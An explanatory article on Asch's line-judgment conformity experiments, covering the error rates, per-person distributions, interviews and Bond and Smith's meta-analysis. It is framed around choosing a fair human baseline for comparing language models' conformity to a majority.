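# Asch conformity rates and the choice of a human baseline for language models

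## The Asch experiment and how it was run

The Asch experiments are studies of conformity that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran with American college students and published between 1951 and 1956. A participant judged the lengths of lines alongside several other students, who had secretly agreed to give the same wrong answer on some of the judgments. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. When the group gave the wrong answer, participants made errors on roughly a third of the judgments. Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots, now often use that third as the human rate and compare it with the rate at which a model conforms to a stated majority. Whether the comparison is fair depends first on what Asch counted and in which of his experiments.

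The other students in the room were confederates, people who pose as participants and answer as the experimenter has instructed. On critical trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. On the remaining trials, which Asch called neutral, they answered correctly. Yielding means giving the majority's wrong answer on a critical trial, regardless of the reason. The yielding rate is the share of all the real participants' answers on critical trials that match the majority's.

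### One session

*Studies of Independence and Conformity*, a monograph by Asch (1956), gives the most detailed description. In this series, a fellow student who was a confederate told the participant that an experiment in visual discrimination was about to start and needed one more person. The others were already waiting in the room or the corridor. When the experimenter appeared, they sat down in two rows, leaving the second-to-last seat in the second row free for the participant, who therefore heard every answer except one before giving his own.

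The experimenter put two white cards on the ledge of the blackboard. One showed a single vertical black line, the standard. The other showed three lines, numbered 1 to 3, one of which was exactly as long as the standard. This matching line was always 40 inches away from the standard. The experimenter told the group that there would be 18 such comparisons, asked them to be as accurate as possible, and called on each person in turn to say the number of the matching line aloud. A few confederates asked him to clarify the instructions so that everyone would seem equally new to the task.

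The first two trials were neutral, and everybody agreed. The third was critical: the standard was 3 inches long, and one confederate after another picked a line of 3¾ inches. On the fourth, also critical, they matched a 5-inch standard with a 4-inch line. The fifth trial was neutral and the next four were critical. The experimenter then repeated all nine comparisons without a pause, so 12 of the 18 trials were critical. The full series took about 20 minutes.

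The confederates did not argue with the participant. Asch had told them to speak clearly and firmly, not to look straight at the participant, and not to act surprised at his answers. Participants who disagreed with the group still showed strain. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), an article for *Scientific American*, describes dissenters pausing before answering, lowering their voices or smiling in embarrassment. *Grupės įtaiga asmens sprendimams* (Ašas, 2024), an abridged Lithuanian translation of Asch's first report from 1951, describes a student who never gave in but began whispering his answers with an apologetic smile, and once muttered to his neighbour that he was contradicting everyone all the time.

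Immediately afterward, the experimenter interviewed the participant about their reactions and fully explained the deception. If a participant showed suspicion during the session, Asch stopped it and discarded the results, which he says happened in only a few cases.

### The lines

The 12 critical trials used three sets of lines, each shown four times. For each set, the confederates twice chose the wrong line closer in length to the standard, which Asch called a moderate error, and twice chose the one further from it, which he called an extreme error. The monograph includes a count of participants' errors on every trial, so readers can calculate an error rate for each set.

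| Standard | Moderate wrong line | Extreme wrong line | Participants' errors, moderate trials | Participants' errors, extreme trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in | 3¾ in | 4¼ in | 26% | 30% |
| 5 in | 4 in | 6½ in | 36% | 33% |
| 8 in | 6¾ in | 6¼ in | 53% | 42% |

The same participants, facing the same confederates, erred about a quarter of the time on one kind of trial and more than half the time on another. Error rates on individual trials ranged more widely, from 17.1% on the first critical trial to 54.5% on the fourth. The famous average therefore depends partly on which lines Asch chose. A different set of cards, just as easy for a person judging alone, could have changed the average by several percentage points.

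### Two series, often confused

Asch ran the experiment in two phases and published the later one first. The early series, reported in his textbook *Social Psychology* (1952), had 12 trials, seven of them critical. The later series had 18 trials, 12 of them critical, and first appeared in the chapter *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (1951). The popular article of 1955 and the monograph of 1956 followed with a larger sample. So "12 trials" can mean all the trials in the early series or only the critical trials in the later one, and a paper that cites the textbook for 12 critical trials has confused the two.

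According to a footnote in the monograph, the confederates also played a somewhat more active part in the earlier experiments. Asch's untested impression was that making them more passive left the results unchanged, "as far as we could judge". Rod Bond and Peter Smith's *Culture and Conformity* (1996), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of 133 experiments with Asch's line task, treats the textbook series and the monograph as separate studies. It puts the 95% confidence interval for the textbook's error rate at plus or minus 10 percentage points, so an exact repetition could differ by that much by chance alone.

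For the 1951 chapter Asch used 50 male college students, each facing seven confederates in a group of eight. The monograph covers 123 participants, all of them white men aged 17 to 25, from three institutions:

- 70 from a small private college of high standing, where the confederates were often acquaintances of the participant and sometimes friends. They made errors on 33.4% of critical trials.
- 25 from a large metropolitan college (43.0%).
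- 28 from a state teachers college (39.3%).

The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant, which puzzled Asch because the groups differed so much socially and intellectually. He conjectured that the private college's students were in the hardest position, since they most often had to contradict friends and acquaintances they would meet again.

Asch gave inconsistent figures for the size of the majority. In one passage of the monograph, seven to nine is the size of the whole group. In another, it is the size of the majority alone, with only five or six in a few sessions. In the 1955 article, the same 123 people face six to eight opponents. That figure is probably the one to use, since it matches a group of seven to nine minus the participant. The discrepancy matters little here because Asch found that adding confederates beyond three or four had little further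 effect.

### What people do alone

Asch needed a control group because a wrong answer given among confederates might come from poor eyesight, inattention or lines that were hard to tell apart. He had 37 students from another, comparable college judge the same lines with no majority present, writing down their answers without knowing what their neighbours had put.

Of the 37 control participants, who answered alone, 35 made no errors on the 12 critical comparisons, one made a single error, and one made two. That is three errors in 444 answers, or 0.7%. Since people answering alone were almost always right, nearly all the errors in the main experiment must come from the presence of the group.

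Writers who cite the experiment rarely mention its six neutral trials. On these, the control students made six errors in 222 answers (2.7%), while participants who had just heard a unanimous correct majority made three in 738 (0.4%). This suggests that the group also pulled people towards its answer when it was right. Counting all 18 trials, the control error rate is about 1.4% rather than 0.7%, which is still tiny but suggests that the lines were not quite as easy to judge as "less than 1 per cent" implies. Control students also wrote their answers in private while participants spoke theirs in public, so Asch's design cannot separate the effect of hearing a majority from the effect of answering in front of one.

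### Where 37% and 32% come from

In the 1956 report, participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of critical trials. The totals from the report's table are 542 errors in 1,476 answers, or 36.7%. The 36.8% seems to come from dividing a rounded mean of 4.41 errors per participant by the 12 critical trials.

The 32% error rate comes from Asch's 1951 chapter, in which he found that 68% of answers were correct. In the same chapter, he compared later variants of the experiment with this rate. In one variant, a second person in the room always answered correctly, and Asch reports that errors fell to 5.5%.

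The 32% error rate from 1951 can be confused with a figure in the 1955 article, where participants who faced exactly three confederates erred 31.8% of the time. The 1955 figure comes from a separate experiment on majority size. The phrase "about a third" is even harder to trace, because Asch used it for both the 32% of 1951 and the 36.8% of 1956.

The two figures are compatible. A footnote in the monograph mentions an earlier "preliminary abstract of the present studies", most likely the 1951 chapter. If so, 32% is an interim result from the first 50 participants and 37% is the result from the full sample. Chance alone could also easily produce a five-point gap in samples of this size.

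A more serious problem is that neither figure is strictly a yielding rate. Asch counted every error on a critical trial, whether it matched the majority's answer or only went in its direction. On an extreme trial, a participant could compromise by choosing the moderate wrong line. In one experiment Asch describes, the majority always made the extreme error, and 42% of the participants' errors were moderate. If the same share held for the six extreme trials in the monograph, about 109 of the 542 errors did not repeat the majority's answer, and the true yielding rate would be near 29%. This is at best a rough estimate, because it applies a percentage from one experiment to another, but it lowers the human figure by more than the difference between 32% and 37%. The 1955 article obscures this problem by describing the entire 36.8% as acceptance of the majority's wrong judgments.

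### Why people went along

The error counts don't show why participants yielded. The usual terms for the reasons come from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They define normative influence as influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another", which in Asch's room means going along so as not to stand out or invite disapproval. Informational influence is accepting what others report "as evidence about reality". They thought both were at work in Asch's experiment. They pointed out that someone with his eyes closed would be quite reasonable to trust a unanimous group who could see the lines, whereas the participant faces a conflict because he can see the lines too.

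Asch's interviews suggest that people yielded for a mixture of reasons. Among those who had yielded on at least half the trials, Asch distinguishes a few who said the majority's answers had come to look correct, a larger number who decided that their own eyes must be at fault, and others who knew the group was wrong but could not bear to differ. On this account, most of the heavy yielders were treating the group's answers as evidence. Bond and Smith instead see good support for the view that people in Asch-type studies comply in public and keep their own opinion in private. The interviews deserve some caution because Asch also found that all the yielding participants underestimated how often they had yielded, and people who misremember how often they gave in may not be reliable about why. It is also easier to tell an experimenter that you doubted your eyes than that you were afraid of looking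 odd.

One way to separate the two influences is to hide the participants from each other. In the Crutchfield procedure, named after the psychologist Richard Crutchfield, participants sit in separate booths and see false reports of the others' answers. Deutsch and Gerard used a similar setup, in which four students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Each believed that he was Subject No. 3, and a hidden accomplice worked the lights that supposedly showed the other three's choices. The method needs no actors posing as participants and tests four people at once. It also removes the others' visible reactions and much of the embarrassment, so its results are not interchangeable with those from Asch's classroom. Bond and Smith criticize researchers for comparing the two as if they were interchangeable.

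### Which number to quote

The best figure to quote for Asch's own result is 37%, from the 1956 monograph. It is based on the full sample of 123 and on the version of the task that Asch described most completely, with a control error rate of 0.7% on the same comparisons. The 32% figure is correct only when citing the 1951 chapter, which reported on 50 students.

The 37% figure should be described as the error rate on critical trials among young American men who answered aloud in front of six to eight confederates. This description matters most when the figure is compared with a language model's results. If researchers count only the model's exact repetitions of the majority's answer, 37% is too high for the human baseline, perhaps by eight points.

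## Choosing the statistic: share of answers or share of people

The 37% figure is an average over answers. Textbooks report at least as often that about three quarters of the participants in the same experiment went along with the group on at least one critical trial. This second figure, the ever-yielded share, is about twice as large as the first, so anyone comparing a human rate with something else has to know which of the two they are using.

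### How the errors fell across 123 people

Asch's monograph gives the number of participants who made each possible number of errors on the 12 critical trials:

| Errors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The 37% figure represents 542 errors, an average of 4.4 per participant, but only 13 people made four or five. The most common score was zero, with smaller peaks at three and eight, and just over half the participants made three errors or fewer. The 35 people with eight or more errors made 62% of all the errors. Although the group as a whole yielded about a third of the time, that rate therefore describes almost none of the participants well.

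To turn these counts into a share of people who "conformed", one has to choose a cut-off, and the answer depends almost entirely on that choice:

| Cut-off for "conformed" | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one error | 94 | 76% |
| At least three errors | 76 | 62% |
| At least six errors (half the trials) | 46 | 37% |
| At least ten errors | 16 | 13% |
| Errors on all twelve trials | 6 | 5% |

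The other 29 participants, 24% of the sample, never erred. Asch used the cut-off of three when he analysed his interviews. He called people with up to two errors independent because control students also made up to two. The 37% in the third row is a share of people, and it matches the famous error rate, a share of answers, by coincidence. A writer who says that "37% of participants conformed" has probably confused the two.

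These counts include all errors, but some errors did not repeat the majority's answer. Asch counted 50 such errors, known as compromises, on the extreme trials. Without them, 492 of 1,476 answers, exactly one third, repeated the majority's error. This direct count replaces the 29% estimate, which used a proportion from another of his experiments. The 37% figure therefore overstates the yielding rate by three to four percentage points, not eight. Five participants made no errors other than compromises, so the share of people who repeated the majority's error at least once is about 72%.

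The same table therefore supports two arithmetically correct statements, that most people conformed (76%, or 62% by Asch's own cut-off) and that most answers were independent (63%).

### Why the two shares come apart

Suppose two groups of ten people each face ten critical trials. In the first group, three people yield on every trial and the other seven never do. In the second, everyone yields on three trials. Each group gives the majority's wrong answer 30 times in 100, so the yielding rate is 30% in both. The share of people who yielded at least once is 30% in the first group and 100% in the second.

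The yielding rate alone only loosely limits the share of people who ever yielded. If *n* people face *k* critical trials each and yield at a rate *r*, they yield *rnk* times in total. Each person can yield at most *k* times, so at least *rn* people must have yielded. The number of people who yielded is highest if each did so only once, which gives *rnk* people, or all *n* if *rnk* is larger than *n*. The share therefore lies between *r* and the smaller of *kr* and 100%. For an error rate of 37% over 12 trials, the share of people who ever erred could be anything from 37% to 100%.

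Asch's own results include several mismatches between the two statistics. Nearly the same share of participants erred at least once at the private college (76%) and the teachers college (75%), but the error rates were 33.4% and 39.3%. In a small variation with 14 people, participants wrote their answers down while the confederates spoke theirs. The error rate fell by two thirds, to 12.5%, but 64% of participants still erred at least once. Judged only by the share of people who ever erred, writing the answers would seem to have made little difference.

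Another variation shows that both statistics can stay close to their values in the main experiment even when the distribution of errors changes greatly. Asch removed the third line from each card, leaving only the correct line and the one the majority chose. The error rate was about 41%, and 13 of 17 participants (76%) erred at least once. But five of the 17 erred on every trial, compared with 6 of 123 in the main experiment, and nobody made between six and nine errors. Asch could not explain this shift to the extremes. With only 17 participants, chance may have contributed.

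The share of people who ever yielded also depends on the number of trials. Someone who has yielded once stays in the count, so the share can't fall as trials are added. Asch recorded the trial on which each participant first erred, so we can calculate the share he would have found had he stopped earlier. The bottom row shows the expected share if everyone had the same 37% chance of erring on each trial, independently of their earlier answers. This share is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of erring on each trial and *k* is the number of trials.

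| Critical trials completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who had erred at least once | 17% | 44% | 50% | 64% | 71% | 76% |
| Expected if all had the same chance each time | 37% | 60% | 75% | 84% | 94% | 99.6% |

In an experiment with two critical trials, most people would never have conformed, but after four more critical trials, most of the same people would have conformed at least once.

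The observed share levels off far below the expected one because people differed from each other and mostly kept responding as they had begun. Asch compared the two halves of the session, which used identical trials. Of the 75 participants with at most two errors in the first half, 63 also had at most two in the second. People who erred on the first critical trial erred on an average of 7.6 of the remaining 11. In a longer version with 36 critical trials, 13 of 19 participants (68%) erred at least once, a smaller share than in the main experiment, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody who had resisted on the first eight trials gave in later. Asch thought participants felt committed to the position they had taken in public, but he could not rule out that independence was a stable trait of some people.

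The error rate is steadier. It was 35% in the first half of the main experiment, 38% in the second half, and 37.6% in the 36-trial version. That is a good reason to prefer a share of answers whenever the number of trials differs between two studies, or between a person and a model.

The margin of error for a share of answers is easy to underestimate, because twelve answers from one person carry much less information than twelve answers from twelve people. Treating the 1,476 answers as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points around the 37%. Calculating it from the 123 individual scores gives 5.7 points. The experiment is about as precise as one with 280 separate people answering once each, so comparisons that use 1,476 as the sample size overstate its precision.

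### The case for independence

Several psychologists argue that Asch's experiment shows independence at least as much as conformity, and that their field is wrong to teach it mainly as evidence of conformity. They start with his aims. Asch complains in the monograph's opening pages that researchers had taken slavish submission as the model for all social influence. He writes that calling the result conformity restates what happened "in the guise of an explanation". He thought striving for independence was as much a fact about people as conformity, and he set out to study the conditions of both.

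Counting answers rather than people, Jetten and Hornsey (2014) observe in *The line between conformity and resistance* that participants dissented twice for every time they conformed. The ratio is exactly 2 to 1 if compromises count as dissent and about 1.7 to 1 if they count as conformity. Asch similarly concluded from the same numbers that the majority had a considerable effect, but that the lines themselves had a stronger one.

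The count of people supports the same conclusion. Nearly five times as many participants resisted on every trial as erred on every trial (29 against 6). Jetten and Hornsey put the share who went along ten times or more at "almost 11 per cent". Asch's table gives 13%, but the two-point difference does not weaken their argument. A blog post first published in 2006, Cognition and Culture's *On conformism among social psychologists*, understates conformity more seriously. It states that 75% of participants agreed with the group less than 25% of the time, but the figure in Asch's table is 38%.

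Jetten and Hornsey then argue that this much dissent is striking because the situation was almost uniquely suited to producing conformity. Participants risked immediate ridicule if they stood out, and they could give a wrong answer about a line without betraying a belief that mattered to them. Jetten and Hornsey cite later research in which people in a minority on an important social issue hardly conformed, and sometimes moved further from the majority.

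The correct answer was in plain view throughout, which should have made resistance easier than in most disagreements, but Asch found that few participants treated the task as trivial. One man who made nine errors said the task was of no importance, but he was so affected that he stuttered during the interview.

The last part of the argument concerns teaching. Friend, Rafferty and Bramel made the complaint in 1990, after surveying textbooks from the 1950s to the 1980s. Jarrett (2015), in *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased*, describes the coverage in those decades as highly tendentious and reports that it has since got worse. His evidence is a survey by the psychologist Richard Griggs, *The Disappearance of Independence in Textbook Coverage of Asch's Social Pressure Experiments* (2015), which examined 20 recent introductory textbooks. Griggs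 found that:

- 14 gave the percentage of answers that followed the majority, and one gave the larger percentage that did not.
- 16 mentioned that about 75% of participants went along at least once, and none mentioned that 95% resisted at least once.
- Three mentioned studies that criticized the conformity interpretation.
- One mentioned Asch's interviews.

A further check of social psychology textbooks gave similar results. These counts show that textbook authors choose the conformity figures, but some omissions matter more than others. A reader who learns that 37% of answers were wrong can work out that 63% were right. A reader who learns only that 75% of participants went along at least once cannot tell how often they did so, and may well imagine that three quarters of them simply gave in. Adding the omitted figure, that 95% resisted at least once in twelve trials, would help little, because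 resisting once is as low a bar for independence as yielding once is for conformity.

### Compared with answering alone

The main weakness in the independence reading is that it compares the share of correct answers with 50% instead of with the control students' results. Nothing in the experiment makes 50% the line between a weak influence and a strong one. The control students' error rate was 0.7%, and the group raised it more than fiftyfold. Without the group's influence, about 99% of the answers would have been right, instead of 63%. Asch insisted that most answers were independent, but he also called the distortion one of "considerable magnitude".

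Careless mistakes also cannot explain the share of people who yielded at least once. Two of the 37 control students (5%) made at least one error on the critical comparisons, compared with 76% of the participants who faced the group. The group affected most of these participants, even under Asch's more lenient cut-off.

The fact that most participants agreed with the group at least once does not show that most were conformists. Joachim Krueger and David Funder's *Towards a balanced social psychology* (2004), which appealed for a less negative view of human behaviour, called the rule behind that inference a "zero-tolerance norm". According to Cognition and Culture, previous analysts had classed a person as conforming if they agreed on a single critical trial, on the assumption that one either states the obvious truth or denies it. Under that rule, a participant who contradicted a unanimous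 group eleven times and agreed once is classed with the six people who erred every time. Applied to the control group, the same rule would imply that 5% of students cannot compare lines, which nobody concludes.

The objection is sound, but it applies only to the share of people, because calculating the 37% of answers requires no decision about who is a conformist. Supporters of the conformity reading can therefore claim that the group had a large causal effect on answers and affected most participants, but not that most participants usually followed the group, since 63% of participants were right on more than half the trials.

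In support of the independence reading, most answers were correct despite unanimous opposition, and a quarter of the participants made no errors. But the counts are not evidence of courage, because they don't show how hard it was for a participant to disagree with the group. Asch noticed that some independent participants were less troubled by the disagreement than others, though they were no more confident in their own judgment.

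### What participants said afterwards

Both sides cite the interviews. Jarrett regrets that textbooks leave them out, since by his account many participants said they agreed out of awkwardness while still certain that the group was wrong. Some did say this, but the full set of interviews is more mixed and supports the independence reading less than he suggests.

The rarest of Asch's three kinds of yielding was yielding without apparent awareness. One man with six errors insisted that he had always picked the line he thought was equal. Asch doubted that the lines had actually looked different to such people. He had no direct test, but he thought it more likely that they had tried to see what the group saw, become confused, and adopted its answer without admitting this to themselves.

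Those who decided they must be wrong suspected their glasses, eyesight, position in the room or an optical illusion. A 20-year-old with ten errors explained that he had learned to expect bad results on such tests because of his poor physical coordination. He said he had no objection to differing from the group and that it was "always a question of accuracy". Others in this category followed the group because they did not want to spoil the experiment with their own inferior judgments.

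The yielders who could not bear to differ did not think the group's judgment was better than their own. Asked his main concern, a man who made eight errors replied, "To merge into the group." He added that giving the group's answer took more effort than giving his own. Asch thought that these participants were in the most painful position because they could not escape it by doubting their own judgment.

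The monograph does not say how many people belonged to each category, and many did not fit neatly into any of them. In the 1951 report, the largest group of heavy yielders blamed their own eyesight, but by 1956 Asch had concluded that the most common reason people gave was the pain of standing alone. This makes it harder to use the 37% as a measure of how much weight people give to others' answers as evidence, because an unknown share of it, perhaps most, came from people who gave the group's answers no such weight.

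Some independent participants also gave answers they doubted. They believed that the group was probably right but still reported what they saw, because the experimenter had asked for it. Others were sure of themselves. One 18-year-old, who yielded once, said that in light of the others' opinions he would call himself wrong, "but I answered as I saw". The 20-year-old with ten errors held much the same belief about the group but chose to go along with it. A correct answer in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that the participant believed it.

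One of the interview's standard questions was whether participants had been tempted to answer as the others did. Among the 107 asked, 45% of the independent (again, up to two errors) and 85% of the yielding (three or more) said yes. Among 94 asked whether a ruler would have proved them right when they disagreed, 87% of those who never erred said it would, compared with 41% of those with eight to eleven errors. Of the 44 asked whether the disagreement concerned them, 82% said it did, and their concern was unrelated to how often they erred.

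These answers may not be fully reliable. Asch kept revising the questions, so different people answered different versions, and he asked most of them before revealing the deception. He judged that the replies as a whole understated the group's effect, and one comparison supports him. He asked 58 participants how often they had answered against their own first choice, and their estimates were too low by four errors on average. He asked another 49 how often they had disagreed with the group, and their estimates were too low by less than one. Ordinary forgetting should have affected both estimates about equally, so the participants seem to have been reluctant to admit that they had yielded. The same reluctance might lead someone to claim that he had known the truth all along, and Jarrett relies on such claims.

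### Can agreement be honest?

In *A nonconformist account of the Asch experiments* (2006), which Cognition and Culture quotes at length, Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer question the assumption, shared by both readings, that each agreement with the group is a failure. Asch held that participants owed the experimenter a truthful report because they had agreed to take part. Hodges and Geyer reply that participants were also speaking to the other people in the room and owed them something too.

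They name three values that a participant has to balance: truth (reporting what he sees), trust (taking seriously what others claim to see), and social solidarity (fitting his view together with theirs without belittling either). He cannot satisfy all three with a single answer, but he might over twelve trials, by stating his own view on most and agreeing now and then to show the others that he had listened and did not think them crazy. On this account, making three errors in twelve is a reasonable way to be truthful about the whole situation, including the fact that seven or so apparently sensible people disagree with him. Jetten and Hornsey adopt a similar idea and compare it to how people mention points of agreement before objecting.

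Hodges and Geyer find an example in one of Asch's early participants, who dissented every time. He added "sir" to his dissenting answers ("Three, sir") and dropped it when everyone agreed. They take the formality as a message to his peers that his duty to the experimenter left him no choice. This interpretation is attractive, but he might equally have been nervous.

The compromises are better evidence for the sort of balancing that Hodges and Geyer describe. On some trials where the majority made its larger error, the other wrong line lay between the correct length and the majority's choice. On others, it lay on the opposite side of the correct length, so choosing it would not have brought a participant closer to the majority. Asch found that participants chose this other line in 49 of the 178 errors on the first kind of trial, and in one of the 81 errors on the second. They were moving towards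 the group while staying as near to the correct length as the card allowed, rather than picking wrong lines at random out of confusion. However, someone who simply wanted to disagree less visibly would be expected to do the same.

Hodges and Geyer expect people to yield more to strangers than to friends, since friends already trust each other and can be blunt. Conformity theories generally predict the opposite, because friends' approval matters more. The low error rate at Asch's private college, where participants often knew the confederates, fits Hodges and Geyer's prediction. But the differences between the colleges may be due to chance, and the private college also deliberately trained its students in self-reliance.

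The participants' own accounts are harder to reconcile with the theory. Asch reports that almost all of them regarded independence as the right course, whatever they had done, and that those who yielded were "rueful but never proud". One man, who yielded only once, said he had just wanted to agree, which sounds like solidarity, but he was also disgusted with himself and nearly asked for another chance at the trial. People may follow rules of tact that they cannot put into words, and those rules vary between cultures, but people do not usually regret a courtesy within minutes. Asch concluded that yielding was not a sign of respect for the majority or of closer feeling with it.

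The theory could also explain only part of the data. Occasional agreement fits the 35 participants who made one to three errors. Together they made 79 of the 542 errors, about 15%. If all 79 were acts of tact, removing them would lower the error rate from 37% to 31%. Most of the errors came from people who agreed with the group on eight or more trials, and someone who agrees that often no longer shows the others that he sees things differently.

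Hodges and Geyer's most specific prediction is that participants will spread their agreements through the session in a pattern that others could recognize as a signal. Testing this requires knowing the order of each person's answers. Asch's monograph gives the totals, the trial on which each first error occurred and the number of errors that followed, but not the individual sequences.

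## Reading the pooled rate in Bond and Smith's meta-analysis

Asch's 37% comes from one experiment on 123 American students. Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times, and an average over the repetitions seems safer to use as a human rate than any single result. The usual source for that average is Bond and Smith's 1996 meta-analysis. Writers quote three of its figures: an effect size of 0.92 (a standardized measure of how much the group changed people's answers), an error rate of 29%, and an error rate of 25% for the closest copies of Asch's procedure. These averages cover different sets of experiments or use different scales. The results of the experiments also vary too much for any average to closely predict the result of a new one.

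### Which experiments they pooled

Bond and Smith searched indexes of psychological research and doctoral dissertations from 1952 to March 1994 for the keywords "conformity" and "group influence". They then went through the reference lists of earlier reviews and of every study they found. An experiment had to meet six conditions:

- Participants judged which of three lines matched a standard.
- They learned the wrong answers of a majority who were present at the time. Separate booths in the same session, as in the Crutchfield procedure, counted as present.
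- Each participant stood alone against a unanimous majority.
- The majority had at least two members.
- Participants were at least 17 years old.
- They had no mental illness or severe learning disability.

The second condition excludes experiments in which participants were only told how absent people had supposedly answered earlier. Bond and Smith also left out conditions that introduced new features into the procedure, such as having participants write down their answer before hearing the group, rewarding the most accurate group, or removing the lines before anyone answered. They excluded nine otherwise eligible studies because the reports lacked the necessary results.

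Many reports contained more than one result. When an experimenter had compared majorities of different sizes, or face-to-face groups with booths, Bond and Smith entered each condition separately. They also separated samples from different colleges or countries and, where possible, men from women. The 68 reports yielded 133 experiments with 4,627 participants, about 35 per experiment.

The 133 experiments came from 17 countries, but 97 were American. Britain contributed ten, Japan five, Belgium four, Brazil three, and France and Fiji two each. The other ten countries had one apiece. Adetula, Adetula and colleagues point out in *Conformity*, an open textbook chapter, that 116 took place in the United States or Europe. At least 105 used students, and the median year of publication was 1968. So the pool covers many more people than Asch's experiment did, but most of them were still American or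 European students.

### From raw errors to d

The experiments had different numbers of critical trials, so four errors in one could mean something quite different from four errors in another. Bond and Smith put them on a common scale by dividing the effect of the group by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual participants' scores spread around their mean:

*g* = (mean errors under group pressure − mean control errors) / standard deviation under group pressure

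This ratio is slightly too high in small samples, so they multiplied it by 1 − 3/(4*n* − 5) to get *d*, where *n* is the number of people who faced the group.

The individual scores in Asch's monograph are enough to work through an example:

1. The 123 participants made 542 errors, a mean of 4.41. The 37 control students made three, a mean of 0.08. The difference is 4.33 errors.
2. The standard deviation of the 123 scores is 3.84 errors.
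3. Dividing 4.33 by 3.84 gives *g* = 1.13.
4. The correction for 123 people is 1 − 3/487, or 0.994, which gives *d* = 1.12.

The group therefore raised the average participant's errors by a little more than one standard deviation. (This value is not one of the 133 in the meta-analysis, because Bond and Smith entered Asch's samples separately.)

A more common version of the formula pools the standard deviations of the two groups, on the assumption that both populations vary equally. That assumption fails badly here because control participants make almost no errors and so hardly differ from one another, while people who face the group range from no errors to errors on every trial. Pooling would also make the result depend on the number of control participants. With Asch's 37 control students, the pooled formula gives 1.28. With 123 control students who made errors at the same rate, it would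 give about 1.59, although the group's influence would be the same. Using only the standard deviation under group pressure avoids this problem.

Bond and Smith averaged the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Each weight is one divided by the sampling variance, which their formula gives as 1/*n* + *d*²/(2(*n* − 1)). Asch's 123 participants would get a weight of 75, and an experiment with 20 participants and the same *d* would get 12.

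The second term of the variance grows with *d*, so a large effect gets less weight than a small one from a sample of the same size. With 35 participants, an experiment with *d* = 2 gets just over a third of the weight of one with *d* = 0.5. This lowers the weighted mean and probably explains part of the gap between it (0.92) and the unweighted mean (1.06). The median was 0.96.

### Why 29%, 25% and 37% differ

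Bond and Smith also report the mean error rate, which is easier to interpret. It was 29% across all experiments, with individual experiments ranging from 0% to 60%. The mean was 25% for experiments that used exactly Asch's 1956 lines and live confederates.

| Error rate | Experiments it covers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | Asch's main experiment | How often did his own participants err? |
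| 25% | Repetitions with his 1956 lines and live confederates | What do other researchers usually find when they copy his procedure? |
| 29% | The whole collection, including booths and other sets of lines | What has the line task produced on average, in all the versions researchers chose to run? |

Sampling error alone does not easily explain the gap between 37% and 25%. Asch's 37% has a margin of error of 5.7 points, so the lower end is about 31%. Something about his participants, his period or his way of running the sessions probably produced more errors than later researchers usually found. Bond and Smith did find that conformity in American experiments had declined since the 1950s.

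The 29% has a less definite meaning than the other two, because it depends on the mix of experiments. If more researchers had worked in Japan or fewer had used booths, the average could have been different even if people behaved the same way. It is also not obvious why the full collection has a higher mean than the strict replications. Among the American experiments, Bond and Smith found no overall difference in effect size between those that used different lines.

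The 25% is the natural comparison for a new experiment that copies Asch closely, but it is unclear how many experiments it is based on. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, attribute it to 44 strict replications. The text of the meta-analysis doesn't give a count of strict replications. It gives 44 as the number of American experiments that used confederates and Asch's 1956 lines "or a minor modification of them", which is a looser standard. Across all countries, 51 experiments used the 1956 lines unchanged, so there were at most 51 strict replications.

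Asch counted compromises as errors in his 37%, and replications that copied his scoring would have done the same. The 25% and 29% are therefore probably a little higher than the true yielding rates.

### How far the experiments disagreed

The 95% confidence interval around the mean effect size is narrow, from 0.89 to 0.96. It would be a useful guide to the next experiment if all 133 experiments had measured the same underlying effect and their results differed only by chance. Bond and Smith tested that assumption with *Q*. To calculate it, they squared the distance between each experiment's *d* and the weighted mean, multiplied the square by the experiment's weight, and added up the results.

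*Q* was 450.80. If chance were the only source of variation, *Q* would be near its degrees of freedom, 132 (the number of experiments minus one), and would rarely differ from that by more than about 30.

A statistic that came into use after 1996, I-squared, turns this into the share of the observed variation that exceeds what chance would produce:

I² = (*Q* − degrees of freedom) / *Q* = (450.80 − 132) / 450.80 = 71%

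About 71% of the variation between the results is therefore heterogeneity, and about 29% is sampling error. (The error rate is also 29%, but this is a coincidence.) I-squared is a proportion, so it does not measure how large the differences are in absolute terms.

The individual results, which Bond and Smith list to one decimal place, give a better idea of how much the effects vary. If every experiment had 35 participants and a true effect of 0.92, about 95% of the results would fall between 0.5 and 1.3, and six or seven of the 133 would fall outside that range. More than 40 did. This is only a rough check because sample sizes varied, but chance alone would produce far fewer. Without the seven lowest and seven highest results, the effects still range from 0.3 to 2.0.

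The confidence interval does not reflect this spread because it describes only the uncertainty about the average. Adding experiments narrows it even if their results differ widely, just as measuring more people gives a more precise average height without making people more alike. To predict the result of a new experiment, we need to know how much the true effects vary, which we can estimate roughly from *Q*. Dividing its excess over 132, about 319, by the total weight of the experiments, about 3,100, gives a variance of 0.10, or a standard deviation of 0.32. If the true effects are normally distributed around 0.92, about 95% of them lie between 0.3 and 1.5. That range is about 18 times as wide as the confidence interval, and the results of new experiments would vary even more because of sampling error.

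A few outliers cannot account for the disagreement among the results. Bond and Smith removed the most extreme results one at a time until the rest varied no more than chance would explain. They had to remove 38 of the 133, or 29%, which they describe as more than usual for a meta-analysis. The weighted mean hardly moved, ending at 0.90, because the results scatter on both sides of it.

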